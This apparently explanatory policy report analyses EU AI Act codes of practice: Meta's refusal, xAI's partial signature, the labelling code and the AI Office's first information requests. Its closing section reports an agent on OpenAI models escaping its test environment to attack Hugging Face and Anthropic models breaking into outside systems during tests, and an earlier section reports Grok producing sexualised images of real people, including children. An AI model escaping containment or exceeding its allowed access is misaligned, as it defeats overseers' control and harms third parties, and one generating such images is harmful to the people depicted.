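Neither of Kaplan's reasons explains why Meta refused the whole code. According to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), the Commission had already clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters. CCIA's statement did not criticise the transparency chapter, which mostly organises information that Article 53 requires anyway. Meta could have signed that chapter and declined the other two. Like X two years earlier, it rejected an entire code although its stated objections concerned only parts of it.

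### Companies that signed

Before Kaplan's announcement, OpenAI and Mistral had said they would sign. Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU's AI Code of Practice* also lists Anthropic among the developers that had promised to join. At about the same time, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters, "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the documents", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. Smith also welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry.

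Google shared many of Meta's complaints but agreed to sign the code. In February 2025 Kent Walker, who runs global affairs at its parent company Alphabet, called the draft a "step in the wrong direction", according to Nover in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*. When Walker announced the decision to sign in late July, he warned that the Act and the code risked slowing AI development in Europe. *Google Will Sign EU's AI Code of Practice*, a newswire report, lists three specific worries: departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets.

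The first of these is close to Meta's claim about scope. The worry about trade secrets is less convincing, because Article 53 already requires the documentation and obliges the AI Office to keep it confidential. Google evidently decided to accept a code it thought flawed, so disagreement with the text can't fully explain Meta's refusal.

### Companies that stayed away

The European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026 included no major Chinese developer. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that have not signed. Unlike Meta, they did not publicly refuse to sign. A recital in the DSA lets the Commission take an unexplained refusal into account, but the AI Act has no equivalent, so their silence does not count against them. Like Meta, they still have to show alternative adequate means of compliance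 for models they place on the EU market.

Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, which may give them less reason to sign the transparency chapter, because Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. The exemption doesn't cover the copyright policy or the public summary of training content, so it gives a company no reason to avoid the copyright chapter.

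Outside groups still judge companies that did not sign the code by its rules. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers against the code's rule on external evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have accepted the code's safety chapter, while Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which leaves Meta as the only American company of the eight to have turned it down.

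### From 26 signatories to 21

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced about 26 signatories, according to Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. In September 2026 the Commission's website listed 21, plus xAI for the safety chapter. Every large company on the first list was still there.

The list had grown at first. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 names, with xAI shown separately. Two of them, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and the French software company LINAGORA, were missing from the early August 2025 copy on the Chinese legal website ciplawyer.cn (2025). Without those two the total is 26, so the original figure probably left out xAI.

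By 1 August 2026 the European Commission had dropped eight names and added one, AI Studio Delta, bringing the total to 21. The eight were Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. The Commission gave no reason for the change on its page.

Some of the eight may have withdrawn before the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, as any signatory may do. It seems more likely to me that the Commission removed ineligible signatories from the list. Only current or future providers of general-purpose models can sign, and none of the eight is a well-known developer of such models. Sometime between April and August, the Commission's page also began to mention a taskforce of signatories chaired by the AI Office, and the Commission may have checked eligibility when setting up its membership.

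Under either explanation, the early figure of 26 made the code look more widely accepted than it was. A small firm that trains no general-purpose model gives up very little by signing. The decisions that matter are those of the few companies covered by the safety chapter, and these had hardly changed in a year.

### What Meta has to do instead

Meta has to show on its own that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission has warned companies outside the code to expect more requests for access to their models, so refusing to sign would have been a poor way to avoid external evaluation. Meta may now face evaluators chosen by the regulator instead of ones it could have chosen itself.

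Meta's most obvious starting point for comparing its safety measures with the code's is the Frontier AI Framework, which it published in February 2025, five months before the final code. The framework sets risk thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, and provides for stopping development if a model reaches the critical level and Meta can't reduce the risk. It uses the code's basic method of fixing limits in advance and setting consequences for crossing them. But the 2025 version did not set thresholds for loss of control or harmful manipulation, which the code requires every signatory to assess. Meta would have to explain how it deals with those two risks, or why Article 55 does not require it to.

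Meta has until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as older Llama models, comply. Any of its 2026 Muse models that it places on the EU market must comply from the start.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Regulators can request the technical documentation, but the AI Act does not require Meta to publish its case for alternative adequate means. The main exception is the summary of training content, which Article 53 requires every provider to publish using the AI Office's template. The code leaves that summary to the template, so Meta must meet the same requirement as Google and OpenAI.

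Signing the code adds little to what a company must publish. The code only encourages signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy, and it requires them to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticised this as a serious limit on public scrutiny. Meta's refusal therefore kept more information from the AI Office than from the public, though the AI Office can demand that information from Meta under the Act.

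## xAI signs only the safety chapter, 2025

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, turned down two of the three chapters of the AI model code, which Meta had rejected entirely. On 31 July 2025, thirteen days after Meta's announcement, xAI wrote on X that it supported AI safety and would sign the chapter on safety and security. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions over-reach, Shah reported for Reuters in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The company did not answer when Reuters asked whether it would sign the other two chapters, and it has not signed them since.

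xAI directed these complaints at the AI Act as well as the code, though the Act still binds it. The complaint about copyright has some basis, since parts of the copyright chapter do go beyond the wording of Article 53. The complaint about innovation is vaguer, because xAI named no requirement.

xAI accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and refused the two short ones. It had already started work on safety. In February, while experts were still writing the code, xAI (2025) published a draft risk framework meant for future versions of Grok. The copyright chapter, by contrast, would have required new promises to rightsholders from a company that trains its models on vast amounts of public internet data.

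### The safety duties and xAI's record

xAI promised in February to update its draft within three months. The next version, which xAI (2025) dated 20 August, took six and came out three weeks after the company said it would sign. A third version followed in December. Both of these later versions dealt with two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control.

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 is much closer to the chapter. It covers the chapter's four mandatory risks, from mass-casualty weapons to harmful manipulation, and cites the chapter for them in its footnotes. xAI made this change eleven months after promising to sign and about a month before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, so the approaching deadline may have influenced the company more than its signature did.

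The table compares that framework with four of the chapter's main duties. The details on model reports and incidents come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies and summarises parts of the code.

| Duty under the chapter | What xAI has published |
|---|---|
| Adopt a safety framework that covers the four risks | A framework that covers all four |
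| Assess the risks before release, and hold the model back if they are too high | A promise to release only models whose risks are acceptable, with no figures for what is acceptable |
| Give the AI Office a report on each model, including the principles it should follow, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt | No section on model reports |
| Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving them | A promise to give authorities the incident report by the legal deadline, when the law requires one |

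The most serious weakness of xAI's framework is that it refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" without defining them or giving figures, so a reader cannot tell what test result would stop a release. Unlike xAI's framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on risk tiers for each of the same four risks, as well as sections on model reporting and input from external experts.

This does not prove that xAI has broken its commitments. Signatories don't have to publish most of this material, so the AI Office may have a fuller version. xAI may also have filed model reports that nobody outside the Commission has seen.

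In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F overall and a D for its safety framework, and the company fell from fourth place to seventh. The seven experts on the grading panel found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release, so they considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The panel's evidence ended on 3 June, before the new framework. xAI has since made an acceptable assessment a condition of release, which answers the criticism on paper, but the condition is hard to check without defined thresholds.

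The grades also do not match which companies signed the code. Meta, which signed none of it, got a C- for its framework, while Mistral signed every chapter and got an F because it had not published a framework. The panel relied on public documents and a survey that xAI did not answer, so companies get little credit for what they report privately to the AI Office. The panel's standards are also stricter than the law's. Still, the grades do not suggest that companies that signed the safety chapter have better safety practices.

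### Transparency and copyright without the code

Because xAI did not sign the transparency and copyright chapters, it has to show by alternative adequate means that its documentation and copyright policy meet Article 53. xAI can still fill in the code's documentation form, but the form would not count as an accepted way to show compliance, and xAI would have to explain why its answers satisfy the Act.

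Outsiders can see only one part of this work, the mandatory summary of training content on the AI Office's template. Maynard, who maintains a dataset of these summaries, found at first that xAI had not used the template. Anthropic and Mistral, which had signed the whole code, had not used it either.

xAI's first summary, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026, six days before the model reached the EU market. Later that month, as noted in Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, xAI was the first provider in the dataset to publish a summary without signing the code. That is a mistake, because the same dataset already included a model from Meta.

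xAI reported more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the template's top bands, which have no upper limit, so they do little to distinguish one company from another. xAI also ticked all six types of source, including licensed data, web crawling and its own users' conversations with Grok.

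The template asks for the most relevant domain names that a company's crawler visited. xAI listed only types of website, such as patent databases and document-sharing platforms. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found that no provider had named the sites it crawled.

xAI's answer on copyright is thinner still. Asked which opt-out methods it honours, xAI wrote that it respects "opt-out signals" and gave the example of X users who have opted out of training. The example is of little use to a newspaper or a photographer with a website, and xAI did not mention robots.txt. xAI may have given the AI Office a better explanation in private. In public, this is all the evidence there is that it meets the copyright duty by other means.

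The same group criticised xAI because its section on illegal content mentioned neither the removal of child sexual abuse material nor any relevant measures. The section does omit the removal of that material, but the criticism about measures is too harsh, because xAI listed filtering, keyword rules and automated classifiers for illegal content in general.

xAI's summary is nevertheless no worse than those of the large signatories. In AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running table of grades, Grok 4.5 had a C for transparency and a C for usefulness by December 2026. All the graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic had a D+ for usefulness. The group also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none. None was xAI's, and all 46 came from companies that had signed the whole code. The list is not a full survey, since it leaves out Alibaba and Baidu, whose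 summaries the group could not find in August either. But it suggests that signing the transparency chapter has not made companies more careful about this duty.

### Disclosure laws in California

xAI has drawn a similar line in the United States. A California law known as AB 2013 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. xAI sued to block it on 29 December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing, as Sokhansanj noted in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026).

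Two days after suing, xAI (2025) issued the December version of its risk framework and said it complied with a different California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. That law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. As in the EU, xAI accepted rules on severe risks and resisted rules on data. Sokhansanj points out that the safety law, unlike the other California law, lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. Complying with a law is also weaker evidence of support than signing a voluntary chapter.

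xAI has not done well in court so far. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the training-data law for xAI, criticising its "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The appeal judges who heard the case on 18 November appeared sceptical too, as Atkins reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

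In September xAI told the appeal court that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals, although it had published a partial account for the EU in July. The two positions are compatible if xAI objects only to giving details, because its EU summary identifies no dataset or website, while the California law asks for the sources or owners of datasets. But California has not said how specific the answers must be, and the disclosure xAI has posted there describes its data only in broad groups. The two disclosures suggest that a vague summary reveals few secrets.

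### One owner for X and xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year after he bought Twitter. In March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-share deal that put both under a new parent company, X.AI Holdings. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and acquired X with it. That May, SpaceX described the legal risks around Grok to investors in its filing for a stock-market listing, according to Swift's *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (2026). In August the provider's name on the EU training summary changed from xAI LLC to SpacexAI LLC, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

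When xAI promised to sign only the safety chapter of the AI code, it already owned X, which had left the disinformation code two years earlier. Neither code takes account of the other, although Grok is both a model under the AI Act and a feature of a very large platform under the DSA.

### Grok's sexualised images

X has built Grok into its service since 2024, and the chatbot generates text and images and gives users background on posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, and it produced images showing them undressed or in sexual poses. Vergnolle writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that spread on X. The figure is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

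The Commission opened an investigation under the DSA on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. It is also examining whether X sent it a special risk assessment before introducing Grok's features, which the DSA requires when a new feature has a critical impact on a platform's risks. A failure to send the assessment should be easier to prove, since X either sent it or did not, though X could argue that the features did not have a critical impact.

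Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that the reports should have covered it either way.

X's exit from the disinformation code and xAI's refusal of two chapters had little to do with sexual images, because the code deals with false and misleading content and the two chapters deal with documentation and copyright. The safety chapter, which xAI did sign, came closest to covering them, because it requires signatories to look for risks beyond the four it lists. Yet xAI's framework of June 2026, written five months after the Commission opened its case, does not list sexual images as a risk domain. It allows xAI to assess "other risks"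 but does not name any.

Signing the chapter is also weak evidence that xAI had the staff to carry it out. Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, the year xAI promised to sign, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites from the Washington Post.

The Commission also had a practical reason to use the DSA, since it could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers. X's duties as a very large platform would have been the same even if the group had signed every code.

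By 3 December 2026 the Commission had not decided the case. It has generally moved slowly under the DSA. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, it had opened over a dozen proceedings but fined only three companies, including X for earlier breaches. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened its own investigation in January. In October it announced new restrictions on Grok and began deciding whether X had broken the law. The News' *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* also cites Reuters tests in which Grok still made sexualised images of people after users had told it that those people did not consent.

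EU legislators responded by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The ban has applied under the AI Act since 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced those that already applied to X. The ban does settle whether this risk counts, which the safety chapter left xAI to decide.

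## Meta signs the code on labelling AI-generated content, 2026

A year after refusing the AI model code, Meta signed the labelling code. Independent experts wrote both codes under the AI Act, in a process organised by the AI Office. The differences between the codes may therefore help explain why Meta's decision changed.

Work on the labelling code began in September 2025. Six experts led the process, and more than 187 participants commented over three rounds, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The final text came out on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the duties it covers began to apply.

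### The duties in Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI output so that it can be detected as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable (usable across different companies' systems), robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Deployers have to disclose AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose it if it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. For deepfakes in satire, art and fiction, a discreet notice is enough.

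The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Article 50 therefore doesn't require a private user to label a fake video.

The extra time until December 2026 covered only providers' existing systems, so deployers had to comply from 2 August. Nobody has to mark content that was already available before August, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

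### What signatories promise

The drafters concluded that no single marking technique yet meets all four of the law's requirements, so providers normally have to use two. The first is metadata, information stored in the file with the content, which the provider digitally signs so that tampering can be detected. The second is an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. Anyone can read standard metadata, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A good watermark remains in the screenshot, though finding it requires the right detector.

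*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) allows some exceptions. Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata and needs only a watermark, and plain text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark. One layer is also enough for a device that keeps its output inside a closed environment. A provider may later switch to a single technique if it can prove that the technique works at least as well as two.

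Providers must also offer a free tool for checking whether their system made a given piece of content. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge very heavy users, but regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers always get unlimited free access. Because watermarks are less reliable in plain text, a provider may let only verified experts use the tool to check it.

Fact-checkers who don't know which company's system made an image currently have to upload it to each company's detector in turn, according to IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry. The code gives providers until 2 February 2027 to connect their detectors, for instance through a shared service or a public signpost in the file that shows which detector to use.

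The code sets no limit on how often a detector may fail. Providers must test their marks against screenshots, compression, cropping and deliberate attempts at removal, but they use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

Deployers promise to label deepfakes and the relevant texts with an icon built around the letters "AI". The label must be visible at first exposure, without a click. On videos, it must appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals. Audio deepfakes must open with a spoken disclaimer. The AI Office offers free icons. It tested designs on users in several member states, who found icons with a word such as "modified" clearer than those without one.

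The code contains few commitments for platforms. It only encourages signatories that run a platform to preserve the metadata in content that passes through it and to offer uploaders a way to add a label. Meta could therefore sign without promising anything about how Facebook and Instagram treat deepfakes made with other companies' tools. The DSA partly fills this gap, since Article 35 lists clear marking of deepfakes among its eleven examples of risk-reducing measures.

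### Meta's and Google's reservations

Meta announced in July 2026 that it would sign the code. Reinisch, Meta's vice-president for public policy in Europe, wrote in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that people need tools to identify AI-generated media as it becomes more photorealistic. Reinisch presented the signature as a continuation of existing work. Meta had announced its approach to labelling AI content on its platforms in February 2024, and had more recently released a research demo of a tool that detects images made with Meta AI. The company also belonged to Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum, and to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with a standard for signed metadata.

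Reinisch ended the post by expressing concern that a growing number of labels and disclosures would overwhelm people and make regulation more complex for providers.

Google gave much the same warning when it announced its signature on 24 July. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, wrote that adding rules while the technology was still changing could contradict Europe's goals of competitiveness and simplification, and that overlapping labels risked confusing the people they were meant to help. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) described the short announcement as openly critical in places. Google also had a commercial interest in watermarking, because OpenAI, Apple, Nvidia and other companies were working with it on tools that use its SynthID watermark.

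The complaint about too many labels applies more to the deployers' section than to the one Meta and Google signed. Providers' marks are mostly invisible, and the code doesn't require providers to offer users a button that adds a visible label. The complaint about complexity is more relevant, since providers have to build detectors and connect them by February.

Google had objected more strongly while the experts were still drafting. In comments on the second draft, which appear in the German parliament's lobbying register, Google called the text an improvement but argued that many provisions still lacked a clear legal basis in the Act. Meta made a similar objection to the AI model code in 2025. The second draft had already eased the obligations on providers, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*. Google signed about six weeks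 after the final version came out.

### Who signed and who did not

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. By 18 November, 266 had signed, according to the European Commission (2026), with 103 in the providers' section and 219 in the deployers' section, so 56 had signed both. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed only the providers' section.

The total number of signatories is a poor measure of support among AI developers. Deployers on the list include the jeweller Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors, which may rarely publish deepfakes. The providers' section is also open to some companies that Article 50 doesn't bind, such as those that sell marking and detection tools. The large developers' choices are more informative, especially when compared with their earlier ones. The table includes the AI Pact, a set of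 voluntary pledges that the Commission offered companies in 2024, before most of the Act applied.

| Company | AI Pact, 2024 | AI model code, 2025 | Labelling code, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Providers' section |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed | Providers' section |
| Meta | Refused | Refused | Providers' section |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
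| X and xAI | X refused | xAI signed the safety chapter | Neither signed |

Apple and TikTok, which had stayed out of the AI Pact, are also missing from the labelling code. None of the five absent companies (xAI, X, TikTok, Amazon and Apple) appears to have publicly explained its decision.

Amazon's absence is the most surprising, given its record. Apple is also absent, but it is one of Google's partners on SynthID, so its absence does not mean that it leaves AI images unmarked. TikTok may have stayed out because it sees itself mainly as a platform, and the code has few commitments for platforms.

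xAI's absence matters more, because Grok both generates images and sits inside a platform where they spread. The company's complaints about the AI model code don't explain it, or at least not fully. The labelling code has no copyright chapter, and xAI could say of almost any rule that it harms innovation. The company couldn't have signed selectively this time, since a company must accept every commitment in a section.

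Article 50 binds all five companies wherever they act as providers or deployers. The Commission has stated that not signing the code is not itself a breach, but a company that doesn't sign has the same extra work of justifying its measures as one that refused the AI model code. Signing does not guarantee compliance either, because the authorities still decide whether a signatory meets Article 50 (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*).

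### Why Meta's answer changed

Reinisch did not mention the AI model code or explain why Meta refused it but accepted the labelling code.

One possible explanation for Meta's decision to sign is the way Article 50 is enforced. National authorities enforce much of it, and the European Commission warned that different authorities would individually assess the measures of companies outside the code. The Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) promised signatories that enforcement would focus on whether they followed the code, whichever authority was responsible. The AI model code lacked this advantage because the AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models.

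This is a good reason for an airline or an advertising agency that works in many countries, but a weak one for Meta. Meta's AI assistant runs on Meta's own models and is part of its very large platforms, and either fact is enough for the AI Office alone to supervise a provider. Meta was therefore unlikely to face many national regulators as a provider.

Fines were also closer in 2026. The labelling duties were about to apply when Meta signed that code, whereas the Commission's power to enforce the duties on AI models was more than a year away when Meta refused the AI model code. But the Commission gained that power on the day the labelling duties began to apply, and the maximum fine is the same for both. If the threat of fines had been decisive, Meta should have signed the AI model code that summer too, but it was still missing from the list of signatories in September. The labelling deadline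 was also less urgent because Meta's existing AI systems had until December to comply with the marking duty.

The content of the codes explains more of Meta's decision. Both of the voluntary texts that Meta had refused dealt with training data. The AI Pact covered it alongside labelling, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission’s AI Pact*, and the AI model code has a copyright chapter. The labelling code covers only how a company marks what its products generate. Copyright can't be the whole explanation, because Meta could have declined that chapter in 2025 and signed the other two. But unlike the AI model code, the labelling code also doesn't require outside evaluators or a risk report before release.

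It also helped that Meta already took part in C2PA, whose standard IPTC believes is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata. But the code also requires a free, dependable detection tool for every type of content that a company's systems generate, and Meta's detector was a research demo for images. In 2025, Meta had refused to sign the AI model code even though its own safety framework already used the basic method of that code's safety chapter.

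Overlap with the AI Act may have been enough for Meta to sign this time because the code required less extra work. Article 50 already requires AI-generated output to be marked and detectable, so Meta would have had to build most of the necessary systems anyway. The safety chapter would have committed Meta to giving outsiders access to its most capable models, which the Act doesn't clearly require.

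The Commission maintains that the labelling code adds no obligations to those in the Act, as it did with the AI model code. The new text separates mandatory measures from optional ones more carefully, and the optional ones include several that providers might have resented, such as logging output and detecting content whose marks have been removed. But the code also requires detectors to be free and providers to forbid users to remove metadata, neither of which Article 50 states. Meta could have complained again, with some justification, that the code went beyond the law. It signed anyway, which suggests that in 2025 it objected more to the burden of the extra measures than to their going beyond the law.

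## How the AI Office has treated signatories and others since August 2026

Companies decided whether to sign the AI model code a year before the Commission could enforce the underlying duties, so they had only its statements about how it would treat those that refused. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the first four months only partly show whether it has treated non-signatories as it said it would.

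### What the Commission told companies in advance

In its FAQ on the code, the European Commission had promised to focus on whether signatories followed the code, and had warned other companies that they might face more questions throughout each model's life. It reasoned that signatories benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about their measures, while the AI Office would have "less of an understanding" of how the others comply.

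The Commission set no end date for its leniency towards signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment, and gave the code's cybersecurity measures as an example of what might take time. But it justified the leniency by the code's recent publication, and that reason was much weaker by August 2026.

The AI Office can still question signatories. Its policy also depends on how much it knows about a company, which signing the code affects only indirectly. A company that refused the code would remove much of the reason for extra questions if it described its measures in full. The AI Office would also have a reason to ask extra questions of a signatory that kept quiet about its measures.

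The Commission planned a cooperative first year. According to EUbusiness, it said in July 2025 that the AI Office would work closely with providers, especially signatories. Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers, describes the supervision as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But in March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, even the mandatory summary of training data, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*. Most of the large Western developers had signed the code by then, so the complaint probably covered signatories too.

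### The powers that began on 2 August

The Commission can now demand information and documents from model providers, access models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A request for information must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for misleading answers, according to Mondaq. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

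Detailed rules for the later enforcement steps took effect on 10 August. The rules, which the Future of Life Institute has put online as *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, cover how providers must give access to their models, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how it opens and closes proceedings that may end in a fine. Providers can see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings.

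The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Through these channels, the office could learn about the practices of companies such as Meta without relying on what they tell it. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports its work.

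### The first requests, 24 August 2026

Reports disagree about when the Commission first used these powers. Mätzler gives 24 August and Mondaq gives 29 August, but the later date is ruled out by statements the Commission made on 26 August. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports an interview published that day in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it had used its new powers that week, which began on Monday 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed the requests to MLex the same day. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen made on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026)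 quotes.

The requests covered two subjects. Those on safety and security went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Outside evaluation is in the code's safety chapter but not in the wording of Article 55, so the AI Office seems to use the code to decide what to ask. If so, a company that refused the code would still face questions based on it.

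Euractiv reports that the requests on copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies, while Borak gives that figure for all the requests combined. Both could be roughly right, since few companies make models advanced enough for the security questions.

The accounts also differ on how the Commission chose the recipients. According to Mondaq, the recipients had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. According to Euractiv, either one was enough. The difference matters because several companies that signed the whole code still appeared to be missing summaries for some models. Under Euractiv's account, they could have received a request. Under Mondaq's, any that had been talking to the AI Office would not have.

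The letters were titled "Simple request for information", Mätzler writes. Euractiv explains that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one. Mondaq describes a fine for ignoring a request, with no further request in between. The letters' title fits Euractiv's account better, because Mondaq also notes that, for AI systems, the law distinguishes a simple request, which a company need not answer, from one made by formal decision.

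Mätzler concludes from the letters that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the code or complied with its three chapters "another way". If Mätzler is right, the AI Office treats the code as the standard for all providers, although only the Act binds those that refused to sign.

### Who received them

The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Borak reports that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Even if all 21 full signatories and xAI received a request, at least nine of the more than 30 recipients had signed no part of the code. The number is probably much higher, because several large signatories had published summaries and were in regular contact with the AI Office.

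No public evidence shows that Meta or xAI received any of these requests. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. Meta and xAI had each published a training-data summary for at least one model, so neither was an obvious target for the copyright requests. Wright (2026), in the law firm newsletter *AI Round-Up*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as reported recipients of the security requests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the full code.

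| Company | AI model code | Requests under the AI Act, according to reports up to 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Signed in full | Two each; replies arrived on 24 November; Commission reportedly plans formal proceedings |
| Google | Signed in full | One on security in August |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter | No public report of any |
| Meta | Refused | No public report of any |

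Meta received a formal request under the DSA on 2 December. It concerned "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, and the Commission sent similar requests about Google's and Apple's services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The request was unrelated to Meta's refusal of the AI model code.

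The blanks for Meta and xAI are weak evidence that the AI Office left them alone, since companies rarely announce such letters. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers did not receive the security requests because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them. Signing the code makes such contact easier, partly through the signatories' taskforce, but Meta could also talk to officials without signing.

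### OpenAI and Anthropic

The clearest follow-up concerns two full signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In mid-July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. A configuration error at a testing partner had given the models real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

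Both companies told the Commission before they told the public. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official saying on 31 July that the Commission would see "if we need to follow up more formally". By mid-September the Commission's tone had hardened. A spokesperson said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control, and that the Commission was building secure environments to test models itself, etailment reports.

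In October the Commission formally questioned both companies about the incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek counts two requests to each company, and the earlier ones may be the August letters that Wright describes.

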